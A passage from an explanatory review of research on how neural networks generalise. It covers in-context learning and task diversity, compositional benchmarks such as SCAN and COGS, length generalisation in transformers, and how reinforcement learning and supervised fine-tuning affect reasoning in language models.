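The amount of data needed to learn the counting rule depends on the vocabulary size, K, but not on the number of topics, D. To learn the topics, a model needs more words than there are probabilities to estimate, which is D × K, or about 16,000 for 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32. If there are enough topics, the model therefore learns the counting rule first. Small transformers trained on such documents followed this pattern, becoming better at new topics as the corpus grew, then worse again as they specialised in the training topics. Doubling the number of topics doubled the amount of data at which this switch happened.

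Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the general method will disappear as data grow, unless something such as limited model size or training time prevents it. This seems to conflict with the finding by Raventós and colleagues that more data helped above the threshold. Their 32,768 tasks contained about 262,000 weights, and their main model trained on around two billion examples, or thousands per weight. If the same rule of thumb applies to regression, that was more than enough data to learn every task, so something about the network or its training must have kept it from specialising. That would fit the effects of weight decay and capacity. Nobody knows which of these results is the better guide to large language models, because their training text contains an unknown and probably enormous number of tasks.

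### How different the tasks are

Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the training tasks come from only one part of the space of tasks. Each of their tasks was a set of ten weights, represented as a point on a sphere. They drew the training tasks from a cap around one pole and measured the cap's size by the angle from the pole to its edge, so a 90° cap covers half the sphere and a 180° cap covers all of it.

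Transformers trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse on tasks outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. Noisy answers moved this transition to about 135°, but changing the number of weights or layers left it near 120°. Similar transitions appeared in classification and in some nonlinear problems.

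The researchers also varied the number of tasks from 4 to 2,048. With few tasks, the models failed even on new tasks inside the cap. With many tasks from a small cap, they generalised only within that cap. They needed both many tasks and a wide cap to generalise to the whole sphere. However, models trained on small caps needed fewer examples in the prompt to do well on tasks from the cap.

The untrained region was smaller than the angles make it seem, because in ten dimensions a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface. But a task at the opposite pole is still 60° from the nearest training task. The ideal Bayesian estimator for the cap fails there because it assigns zero probability to tasks outside the cap, so the transformers did generalise beyond their training distribution.

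*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu et al., 2026) proves that a model can generalise to tasks with zero probability density under the training distribution. Suppose each task is to price houses in a different town. In half the training towns, the price depends only on floor area, and in the rest only on garden size. Training never includes a town where both matter, but the model can still learn to price houses there from examples in the prompt.

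Their proof uses a transformer reduced to a single layer of linear attention. For a prompt with n examples, this model computes the average

c = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ,

which approaches the hidden weights w as n grows, if the inputs are independent and have variance 1. It then predicts xᵀPc, where P is a matrix fixed by training. With enough data, P keeps every direction that some training task used and removes the others. In the housing example, it keeps floor area and garden size, so any combination of the two works. If distance to the station never affected prices in training, P removes it, and the model will ignore it however many examples the prompt contains.

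The error for long prompts is then

q sin²θ + σ²,

where q is the number of independent directions in the training tasks and θ is the angle between those directions and the ones the new tasks use. At 0° only the noise remains. At 90° the model does no better than one that always answers zero. Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in a small GPT-2-style transformer.

One proposed explanation is that in-context learning appears to work out of distribution because the new tasks are combinations of training tasks. This can't be the whole explanation for ordinary transformers. Even the smallest cap that Goddard and colleagues used contains tasks whose combinations reach every point on the sphere, yet transformers trained on small caps failed on tasks elsewhere on the sphere. To handle a new combination, a transformer may need training tasks that are spread widely enough, as well as tasks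 that contain all the combination's components.

Training on more tasks can even make a model worse at some new ones. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the error of a similar linear model when training and test tasks emphasise different directions. Adding training tasks reduced the error when the emphasis matched, but could increase it when the test tasks relied on directions that were weak in training. This is probably because the model learned more precisely which directions it could neglect. The paper's measure of the mismatch also predicted the errors of nonlinear transformers on the same kind of problem. A developer who adds thousands of tasks similar to those already in the training data may therefore make the model worse at unusual ones.

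Most of these results concern linear tasks and networks far smaller than a modern language model. The proof by Kwon and colleagues also assumes unlimited training data, very long prompts, and inputs drawn from the same distribution in training and use. Goddard and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers failed when this distribution shifted, and others in which they failed when the relation between inputs and answers took a new form. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a paper on specialised models, cautions that such evidence covers narrower settings than in-context learning in general.

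### Learning a task or retrieving one

On a more sceptical view, a language model doesn't learn anything new from a prompt and only works out which task from its pretraining the user wants. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They assume that each pretraining document has a hidden concept that keeps it coherent, such as its topic and format. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the text so far. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, so the model can infer it in the same way:

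p(answer | prompt) = Σ over concepts c of p(answer | c, prompt) · p(c | prompt).

In the experiments, transformers and an older kind of recurrent network both learned in context after training on small artificial datasets of this kind, although they were not explicitly trained to do so.

When Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on few tasks, the models behaved as if they were taking a weighted average of the tasks they had seen. Transformers trained on many tasks did better on new ones than any such average can explain, so retrieving individual tasks can't fully explain in-context learning in general. But the training tasks and the new tasks were all linear regression. The transformers had learned a method for this family of tasks during pretraining and then applied it to new members of the family. Whether to call this learning a new task or retrieving an old method is partly a matter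 of words. In practice, users need to know how broad the family is.

Longer prompts should affect recognising a known topic and estimating a new one differently. In Cagnetta and Christensen's model, recognising one of D known topics takes a number of words proportional to log D, after which the remaining error shrinks exponentially. Going from 100 known topics to 10,000 therefore only doubles the number of words needed. Estimating a new topic is slower, and in long documents the remaining error only halves each time the document doubles in length. In ordinary language, however, a prompt usually requires both, which makes the error curves hard to tell apart.

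Evidence from inside language models is also mixed. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for internal representations that could carry a task over from one prompt to another. These condensed more evidence as the prompt gave more examples, but they appeared only at certain points in the text, whereas information identifying the task was present throughout. The researchers conclude that models represent new tasks "on the fly". The results show that a representation of the task forms while the model reads the prompt, but a model could also form one for a task it had met in pretraining.

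For the opposite view, Kwon and colleagues cite experiments in which in-context learning with language generally succeeded only on data like the training data. *CL-bench* (2026) tested the ability more directly, with 1,899 realistic tasks that require knowledge found only in the material supplied with them. In February 2026, the best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Retrieval alone should fail on such tasks, so the successes are evidence that models can use new information from a prompt. The failures are harder to interpret because each task had about 17 checks, and a model may understand new material but make a mistake applying it. Newer models have since surpassed GPT-5.1.

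## New combinations of known parts, and longer problems

Many new inputs and tasks are new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose the car maker describes street scenes by ten attributes, such as the weather and the kind of road user, each with ten possible values. That makes ten billion kinds of scene, and its hundred thousand images can show at most one in a hundred thousand of them. Larger collections have the same problem. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that most pairs of nouns and adjectives never occur together in the 400 million captions of LAION-400M. Even plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or missing.

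A system that has learned the parts and the rules for combining them can handle combinations that were not in its training data. Researchers call this compositional generalisation. They often study it with small artificial languages, where they can control which combinations the training data contain.

### SCAN and COGS

In SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018, a network translates simple English commands into actions. "Look left" becomes LEFT LOOK, meaning a left turn followed by a look. "Opposite" doubles the turn, so "look opposite left" becomes LEFT LEFT LOOK. "Twice" repeats the whole phrase before it, so "look opposite left twice" becomes LEFT LEFT LOOK LEFT LEFT LOOK. Anyone who knows what each word does can work out the translation without having seen the command before.

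SCAN's 13 words can form 20,910 commands. There are 34 basic phrases, such as "jump" and "run around right". Each can occur once, twice or three times, which makes 102 possible phrases. Any two of these can be joined with "and" or "after". One more verb that behaved like "jump" would add 9,471 commands, and a person who learned the verb would understand all of them.

In the best-known SCAN test, the training data contain "jump" only as a one-word command, while other verbs occur in all kinds of phrases. The network then has to carry out commands such as "jump twice". The recurrent networks of 2018, which read a command one word at a time, got almost all of these wrong.

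COGS, which Kim and Linzen introduced in 2020, requires a network to write out the meaning of a sentence. It numbers the words from zero, so in "A hedgehog ate the cake", the hedgehog is word 1, the verb is word 2 and the cake is word 4. In slightly simplified notation, the right answer is

hedgehog(1); *cake(4); eat.agent(2, 1); eat.theme(2, 4).

The star stands for "the". The last two terms mean that word 1 did the eating and word 4 was eaten.

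Some COGS tests require lexical generalisation, where a word appears in a new grammatical role. For example, "hedgehog" is always a subject in the training data, but the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object. Other tests require structural generalisation, where a type of phrase appears in a new role. The training data include phrases such as "the cake on the plate" only as objects, but the test includes "The pizza in the oven burned", where such a phrase is the subject.

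Transformers scored close to 100% on many of the lexical tests but 0% on this structural one. Kim and Linzen concluded that new combinations of structures are harder for these networks than new uses of words, and several later papers agreed.

Lake and Baroni made progress on lexical generalisation in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained a standard transformer on many puzzles, each with its own invented language. Each puzzle contained a few instructions with their correct outputs, followed by a new instruction. Since the words changed meaning from one puzzle to the next, the network had to infer the meanings from the examples. It became about as accurate as people and made similar mistakes.

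The same approach solved nearly all the lexical tests in SCAN and COGS, but it failed completely on COGS's new sentence structures and on SCAN commands that required longer outputs than any in training. This may be because the training puzzles for these benchmarks varied what the words meant but not how sentences were built.

### How many kinds of phrase the training data contain

COGS has about 400 nouns but only three ways to build a noun phrase. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, argue that this imbalance accounts for the difference between lexical and structural tests. They define a "constructor" as a rule that builds phrases of a given type. One constructor makes "the cat" and another makes "a cat on a mat". Type diversity is the number of different constructors for a type in the training data. Nouns and verbs also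 count as constructors, so the measure applies to both words and structures.

To test this idea, they added new kinds of noun phrase to COGS but never put a prepositional phrase, such as "in the oven", inside a subject. They then tested small transformers on sentences whose subjects contained prepositional phrases.

| Training data (each row includes the additions above it) | Accuracy on the structural test |
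|---|---|
| The original kinds of noun phrase | 1.7% |
| Participles in subjects ("a dog eating a bone") | 6.2% |
| Participles in objects too | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| New verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The amount of data can't explain the rise, because the first row already includes 60% more sentences than the original COGS, to match the size of the largest dataset. New tenses add variety to verbs but not to noun phrases, and the small gain from them is well within the variation between training runs. The last row is weaker evidence about variety in general, because the invented phrases, such as "the dog a2 a deck", look much like prepositional phrases with a made-up preposition, which may be why they helped.

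A smaller experiment suggests how variety helps. With the original COGS notation, Moisio and colleagues raised accuracy from 0% to 32% by adding participles to both subjects and objects. Adding them only to subjects gave an accuracy of 0.2%. If "a dog eating a bone" occurs as both subject and object, and "a cat on a mat" occurs as one of them, the shared position gives a network some evidence that the two phrases are the same type. Nothing in the data connects the phrases if they never occur in the same position.

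The researchers also made 120 versions of SCAN, with up to 90 invented verbs and up to 90 invented ways of building a verb phrase. They tested the networks on "jump" as before, on the "opposite" construction, and on a third construction that reorders whole phrases. When the training data contained few verbs or constructions, whichever type was being tested, accuracy was between 0% and about 3% on all three tests. With many, it rose to between 60% and 90%. The networks therefore handled structures about as well as words when the training data contained a similar variety of both.

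Adding the wrong kind of variety could reduce accuracy. Accuracy on "jump" was 93% with 90 extra verbs, but fell to 76% when 90 extra verb-phrase constructions were also added. The training set stayed roughly the same size, so each verb and construction then had fewer examples.

These results undermine a popular way of estimating how hard such tests are. Keysers and colleagues had proposed measuring how much the combinations in the test data differ from those in the training data, and on their own dataset accuracy fell as this difference grew. In the SCAN experiments, the test stayed the same and each new constructor made the training data less like it, but accuracy rose.

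Type diversity doesn't explain everything. SLOG, a successor to COGS, has many more structural tests. More varied data and a clearer output format together raised average accuracy on SLOG from 27.7% to 47.7%, but accuracy on subjects with relative clauses rose only from 0% to about 2%. Even the order in which the network had to write the parts of the answer made a large difference on some tests. Results also varied widely between runs, and all the networks were small and trained from scratch.

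### Whether the tests are fair

Before COGS was published, Geiger and colleagues argued that tests like its structural ones are unfair. They defined a fair training set using a very simple learner, roughly a lookup table that records which forms of input each combining rule accepts. If the training data include only simple noun phrases as subjects, a fair test may use a new noun as the subject but not "the pizza in the oven", because that phrase has a logical form the table has not recorded for subjects.

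Jabbar and colleagues (2025) argued that this COGS test is not "well-posed". They found that pretrained language models, whose training data included such subjects in ordinary text, handled it easily.

The COGS training data leave the answer open, because they could come from a language in which prepositional phrases occur only in objects. English has similar restrictions. For example, "him" can be an object but not a subject, so a learner that assumed every object phrase could also be a subject would wrongly accept "Him burned".

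Moisio and colleagues reply that data good enough for a lookup table are sufficient for a fair test but not necessary. People can understand a long, unusual subject they have never met before, so it seems reasonable to expect the same of networks, although the comparison is uneven because a reader has had years of varied English and the network had only COGS. Their experiments are better evidence that training data can support the inference to a new case without including that case. Even without the invented phrases, accuracy reached about 73%, although the training data still contained no subject with a prepositional phrase. But the original COGS supported this inference so weakly that a score of 0% there is little evidence about transformers in general.

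Part of the difficulty also came from the notation. COGS numbers words by position, and prepositional phrases never came early in a training sentence, so low numbers never occurred in the terms for such phrases. Wu and colleagues (2023) weakened this pattern by adding filler words such as "um" and moving some phrases to the front. Accuracy rose from 0% to 20.5%. Two other structural tests in COGS are practically impossible for networks of this kind because the tests require variable names that never occur in the training data.

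### New combinations in images

Uselis and colleagues found that variety had a similar effect with images. They trained networks to name two attributes of each image, such as colour and shape. With three values for each attribute, the training images showed six of the nine possible combinations. Accuracy was nearly 100% on new images of those six but fell by 27 to 95% on the other three. In each dataset, accuracy on at least one attribute fell much less, by 3 to 17%. The networks may have taken a kind of shortcut, recognising the easier attribute directly and using it to guess the other.

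The researchers then gave the networks up to four times as many images of the same combinations, but accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60 to 80% lower than on familiar ones. This result was close to inevitable because the experiment used only three combinations, so each value of one attribute always came with the same value of the other. As with the stars and moons that always appeared in the same corners, no number of such images could show which attribute a label referred to.

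More variety did help, whether the researchers added new values, such as more colours, or showed more combinations of the existing ones. With as many values as each dataset allowed, networks trained on fewer than about 10% of the combinations did no better than chance on the rest. With 25 to 75% of combinations, they reached 60 to 80% accuracy. Accuracy passed 90% on most datasets only when the training images covered more than three quarters of the combinations. That is feasible for two attributes, but for the ten billion kinds of street scene it would require images of more than seven billion kinds.

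Networks could manage with far fewer combinations if their features had the right structure. Suppose the features for an image are simply the sum of a part for its colour and a part for its shape:

u(red square) = u(red) + u(square).

The features for a red circle then follow from three other combinations:

u(red circle) = u(red square) − u(blue square) + u(blue circle).

Uselis and colleagues proved that if a network's features are additive and the parts are sufficiently independent, two combinations for each value are enough to train a simple classifier that gets every other combination right. But the networks they trained from scratch developed strongly additive features only when the training data covered most combinations.

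Large pretrained networks partly had this structure. The researchers tested CLIP and DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without captions, by giving them two combinations for each value. On some attributes, the better of the two exceeded 90% accuracy. CLIP was strongest on colour and DINOv2 on shape, but neither was close to perfect on every attribute. In all these experiments, the researchers used the test images to choose which version of each network to keep, so the figures may be too high.

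### Why longer inputs are difficult

A longer problem is often a new combination of known parts. Adding two 100-digit numbers requires the same steps as adding two 10-digit numbers, only more of them. Yet transformers trained on short problems often fail on longer ones.

One reason transformers can fail on inputs longer than those in training is the way they handle position. A transformer processes text through attention, which lets each item in the input draw on earlier items, selected by content, such as the most recent "a", or by position, such as the item three places back. One common design represents position by learning a separate vector for each place in the input. If the training inputs have at most 50 items, training never adjusts the vector for place 51. Developers can avoid this by starting short inputs at random places, so that every vector receives some training. But the network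 still never has to connect two items 80 places apart during training.

To copy the string "plum", a network that has just written "l" can find the "l" in the original and write the letter after it. This method works for strings of any length if no letter occurs twice, and the only positional information it needs is which letter comes next.

When a network copies "banana", the last three letters it has written don't always determine what comes next, because "ana" is followed by "n" the first time and ends the word the second time. Matching four letters would work here, but longer strings can contain longer repeats. The general solution is to keep track of the position, so that the fifth letter of the copy comes from the fifth letter of the original. The network then has to look back by an amount that depends on the length of the string, and training on strings of up to 50 letters doesn't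 train it to look back 100.

### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs

Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed the RASP-L conjecture, that transformers are likely to generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that a simple RASP-L program can solve. RASP is a programming language with operations that a transformer can carry out, and RASP-L is a version that restricts how a program may use positions. The researchers supported the conjecture with experiments, but they had no proof and hadn't fully defined RASP-L.

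Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that for some tasks, a transformer fitted to short inputs is also right on longer ones. A single algorithm must be able to solve the task at every length, using positions in only two ways. It can use a neighbourhood of fixed size, such as the previous three items, and a repeating pattern, such as odd and even places. The proof assumes a learner that fits all inputs up to length n/2 with the simplest suitable transformer. Once n is large enough, that transformer is also right on every input up to length n.

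The proof works by elimination. A suitable algorithm exists, so the learner never needs a transformer more complex than that algorithm requires. There are only finitely many different algorithms below that limit, even though there are infinitely many transformers. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some length. Once the training data extend to the longest of these lengths, they rule out every wrong algorithm.

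The theorem assumes that the learner has the right answer for every possible input up to the training length, fits them all perfectly, and finds almost the simplest transformer that does so, by a measure that penalises, among other things, attention between distant positions. Ordinary training uses only a sample of inputs and improves the network in small steps, with no guarantee of finding the simplest solution. The theorem covers networks with learned position vectors or none, and it doesn't estimate how long the training inputs have to be.

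Huang and colleagues also showed that some tasks lie outside the class. For any algorithm in the class, if two people each hold half of the input, the first can tell the second everything that matters about their half in a short message, about long enough to state a few counts. A count up to a million takes only 20 bits, but a random string of a million zeros and ones takes a million bits. So no algorithm in the class can copy arbitrary strings, and a similar argument excludes the addition of long numbers. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a transformer will succeed on such tasks, but it doesn't rule out success either.

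In experiments, the theory predicted well where transformers would succeed and fail. The researchers trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 items and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They also tested lengths from 51 to 100, but had used those lengths to choose the training settings. The networks could tell whether a long string contained more ones than zeros, which an algorithm in the class can do by counting both. They could also copy strings longer than those in training if no item repeated, but not if items did.

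The researchers then examined 17 simple pattern-recognition tasks from earlier work. They found suitable programs for 13 and proved that none existed for the other four. Networks succeeded on the 13 and failed on the four. One of the four was to decide whether the last letter other than "e" is a "b". This task looks easy, and recurrent networks learn it without difficulty.

### How long the training examples have to be

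*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first estimates of how long the training strings must be for networks with one or two layers to generalise to longer ones. It showed that such a network gives similar outputs for a long string and a suitably chosen short one. For instance, a one-layer network that compares how often letters occur gives almost the same answer for a string of 10,000 letters as for a short string with nearly the same proportions. Two networks that agree on all the short strings must therefore nearly agree on the long ones.

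The training length that guarantees low error on longer strings grows with the complexity of the task. In Izzo and colleagues' bound for one-layer networks, doubling the number of possible letters can multiply the sufficient length by 64, and halving the tolerated error can multiply it by four. These are upper limits, and real networks may need much shorter training strings. In the group's experiments with small networks, the error levelled off as the test strings got longer, and it did so at a lower level when the training strings were longer.

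A computable bound for deeper networks is possible only for a narrower class of tasks. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, report an earlier proof that no computable formula can give the required length for the broader class that Huang and colleagues studied. They therefore considered transformers that calculate with a fixed number of digits. These can do less. For example, they can't determine at every length which of two letters is more common. The paper derives bounds for these networks that combine the number of training examples with their length.

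Making examples longer can help far more than adding more of them. One task is to detect whether a string contains all 15 letters of a small alphabet. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them about once in 335,000 times, so nearly every example of that length has the answer "no". A random string of 50 letters contains all of them about 60% of the time. Making the examples about three times as long therefore makes positive cases roughly 200,000 times as common. Beyond that point, extra length adds little, and adding examples helps more.

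Henry and colleagues saw this pattern in experiments on three kinds of task, with test strings five times as long as the training strings. For the same total amount of training text, fewer but longer strings often gave better results. Developers can't use the bounds to work out how long the training strings should be for a particular model, because the constants are too large.

### Borrowing length from another task

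A network may learn to solve longer problems in one task from long examples of related tasks. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse order to make carrying easier. These networks failed on longer numbers. The researchers then also trained them on two related tasks with up to 32 digits: adding without carrying, and marking where a carry occurs. In the best runs, the networks could then do full addition on numbers of close to 32 digits.

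Practice at copying the first of two long numbers had no such effect, so exposure to long inputs was not enough by itself. Related tasks also helped each other in copying text and finding paths through mazes. The networks reused some of the same attention components for both tasks, which could explain the benefit. But with identical data, some random starting points led to good results and others did not. The benefit was strongest when neither task's training length was more than about twice the other's.

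The networks in these experiments seldom succeeded on problems much longer than the longest in the related task. Their training data included the new lengths and the steps of addition, but not addition at those lengths, so their success on longer problems was a case of compositional generalisation.

Pretraining on ordinary text and code had a similar effect. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned versions saved at different points during the pretraining of SmolLM-360M, a small language model. The later versions generalised better to longer additions and larger mazes, even though the model could not do the addition task before fine-tuning and the maze symbols were new to it. Tests on networks trained from scratch may therefore underestimate what pretrained models can do with long inputs.

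### Keeping a running total

Some tasks remain difficult for transformers even with plenty of data. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add a series of numbers, counting again from zero whenever the total reached a limit. With a limit of 5, the series 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 gives running totals of 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0. Following a chess game or the value of a variable in a program has the same form, because each move or instruction changes the current state.

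At twice the longest training length, transformers scored about as well as random guessing in every version of the task. Writing out the running totals, which breaks a long problem into short steps, made the task much easier to learn at the training lengths but did not help at twice those lengths. Recurrent networks that gave the total after each number were almost always perfect at the longer length. They update their memory by the same rule at every step, so they process the hundredth number the same way as the fifth. Recurrent networks that had to read the whole series before writing any totals also did little better than chance, probably because their memory was too small to hold the series.

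The transformers' score at twice the length may exaggerate their weakness. They followed the design of GPT-2, in which the model learns a separate vector for each position. Unless the researchers changed this, the vectors for later positions were untrained, and the transformers were likely to fail regardless of what else they had learned.

The results at lengths within the training range avoid this problem. When trained only on final answers, with a limit of 2, a recurrent network needed 64 examples to learn series of up to 20 numbers. The transformer could not learn them even from the largest training set. Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared one network trained on all lengths with separate networks trained on one length each. If a network learns a rule that works at every length, examples of one length should reduce the number it needs of the others. This happened with recurrent networks.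 But a single transformer that wrote out the totals after reading the series needed about 3.6 times as many examples as all the separate transformers combined, so training on one length apparently interfered with learning the others. A developer who wants a transformer to do this kind of task at many lengths may therefore need plenty of examples of each length.

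## What reasoning and reinforcement learning add in language models

A problem can be new to a language model even if every step of its solution is familiar. Suppose a shop has 17 orders of 23 jars each and needs to know how many 30-jar crates to buy. This exact question may appear nowhere in the training text, but the steps are routine. Multiplying 17 by 23 gives 391, and 391 ÷ 30 is just over 13, so the shop needs 14 crates. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out such steps before it answers, and each result becomes part of the input for the next step.

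Step-by-step reasoning replaces one unfamiliar prediction with several familiar ones, which helps only if the model chooses suitable steps and rarely gets one wrong. If each step is right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the answer, a 20-step solution succeeds 82% of the time and a 100-step solution 37%. Models can also struggle to chain familiar steps into a solution of unfamiliar length. In the running-total experiments, small transformers that wrote out every total still failed at twice the training length.

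### Copying solutions or rewarding answers

Developers can use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions to teach a model to reason. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining but computes it only on the solution. The model learns to reproduce the given solution and gets no credit for a different one that also works.

Reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable answers needs only the final answer or, for code, a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program gives attempt i a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), training makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage,

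Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the average reward for that problem and σ the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the right ones have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Any method that reaches the right answer gains, including one the developers never thought of and one that gets there by luck.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared SFT and RL on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that handles text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. In a navigation task, the model followed instructions through city streets, choosing compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. Two further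 tests kept the rules but changed the images, from black cards to red ones and from New York to cities around the world.

| Test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text, relative directions (per step) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images, relative directions (per step) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
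| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation. Further SFT made the model worse on all of these tests, while RL made it better. RL's benefit varied a lot. With new card values, the RL-trained model still failed about 85% of the time. In text navigation, RL raised per-step accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%. If errors were independent, this would raise the success rate on a ten-step route from about 12% to 42%.

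Why RL did better is less clear. Every training prompt stated the same rule, so a model could ignore the rule and still do well under either method. Perhaps RL mostly changes how often a model gives answers it can already give, which may leave its ability to follow a new rule intact. SFT instead trains the model to reproduce particular text in which a king is always worth 10.

The benefit of RL also depended on the set-up. RL failed when Chu and colleagues applied it to the base model without any SFT, because the model's long, rambling replies gave the checking program nothing to reward. It also failed to fix a model that had already had too much SFT on one rule. RL helped much more when the model could revise its answer repeatedly after feedback from the checker. In the text card game, it improved results under the new rule by about 6 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by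 only 0.5 with one round.

The paper's title is too broad a claim about SFT. The FLAN models improved on held-out kinds of task after SFT on dozens of datasets with varied instructions, whereas the SFT data in this paper followed a single rule. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also explains the gap between RL and SFT in terms of data, and proposes to narrow it by filtering the SFT examples.

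### New abilities or more reliable ones

Since RL strengthens attempts that a model already makes, it might only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by allowing models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is

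1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem in only 1% of attempts therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256.

One study compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning (RL), on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model led its RL-trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

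Suppose, for example, that the original model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. RL raises the first success rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but with 256 attempts the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the RL-trained model almost certainly solves only the first.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read an original model's solutions to the 25 hardest questions it had solved in a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that the original model assigned high probability to its RL-trained version's solutions, though they checked only two problems.

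Yue and colleagues conclude that the RL methods of the time did not produce new reasoning abilities. They leave open whether much longer training, or RL in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns, would do so. Whether a model already has an ability is also a matter of degree. As they point out, even random typing would produce a correct solution given enough attempts. For someone who sees only one answer, a rise from 1% to 90% in the chance that it is correct is a large improvement, even if the ability isn't new.

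The same study also tested distillation, in this case fine-tuning a model on long solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model beat its original version however many attempts both were given, which RL had not achieved. R1's solutions contained methods that the smaller model lacked, whereas the solutions in the card experiment all repeated one rule. This difference in data may explain why the two results seem opposed.

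### Training at the edge of a model's ability

GRPO can't learn from a problem that the model never solves. If all attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will produce a success in fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to make such problems usable. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the ones it could barely solve or just failed to solve. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, ran RL, and repeated the process twice.

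Across five models, average pass@256 on competition mathematics rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The retrained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which an original model had failed all 256 attempts. But they also failed in 38 cases that the original models had solved, so some of the gains and losses may be due to chance.

The experiment shows that a little teaching can extend what RL achieves, but it doesn't show that RL can do this alone. Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. One of the models had already learned long-form reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, yet it solved none of the 2024 competition problems on its first attempt. If the test cut off long answers, part of the gain could come from learning to write shorter ones. Ordinary RL raised the pass@256 of another model, Qwen3-8B, on all three test sets, by 24 points on one of them, so the pattern Yue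 and colleagues found is not universal.

Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, did without a teacher and had a program generate new problems throughout training. One task was to calculate exact probabilities for dice, where the program's settings fix the number of dice and of faces. To find useful settings, the researchers scored each problem as

1 − s if at least one attempt succeeds, and 0 otherwise,

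where s is the share of successful attempts. With eight attempts, a problem solved once scores 0.875, and one solved every time or never scores 0. Training favoured settings with high average scores and kept trying small changes to them, such as an extra die.

After 500 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the new method solved 71.8% of the dice test problems, while the best of six other ways of choosing training problems reached 33.3%. On the second-hardest group of problems, the new method reached 72.6% and the standard alternatives stayed below 5.5%. Without the small changes to the settings, overall accuracy was 33.5%. Yue and colleagues had found little difference between six RL algorithms, so the choice of problems may matter more than the choice of algorithm.

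Faro and colleagues excluded the exact test settings from training but included neighbouring ones, so their result shows that the model generalised to harder versions of a task it was trained on. The method also needs a program that can generate problems and check the answers, and such a program is easy to write for dice but hard to write for legal advice. None of these experiments trained a model on mathematics and tested it on a subject like law, so they provide little evidence about whether reasoning learned in one carries over to the other.

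### When the chain of thought itself is unfamiliar

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that a chain of thought reproduces patterns of reasoning from the training data and breaks down when a problem departs from them. They trained models from scratch on letter puzzles so that they could control the training data completely. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate result.

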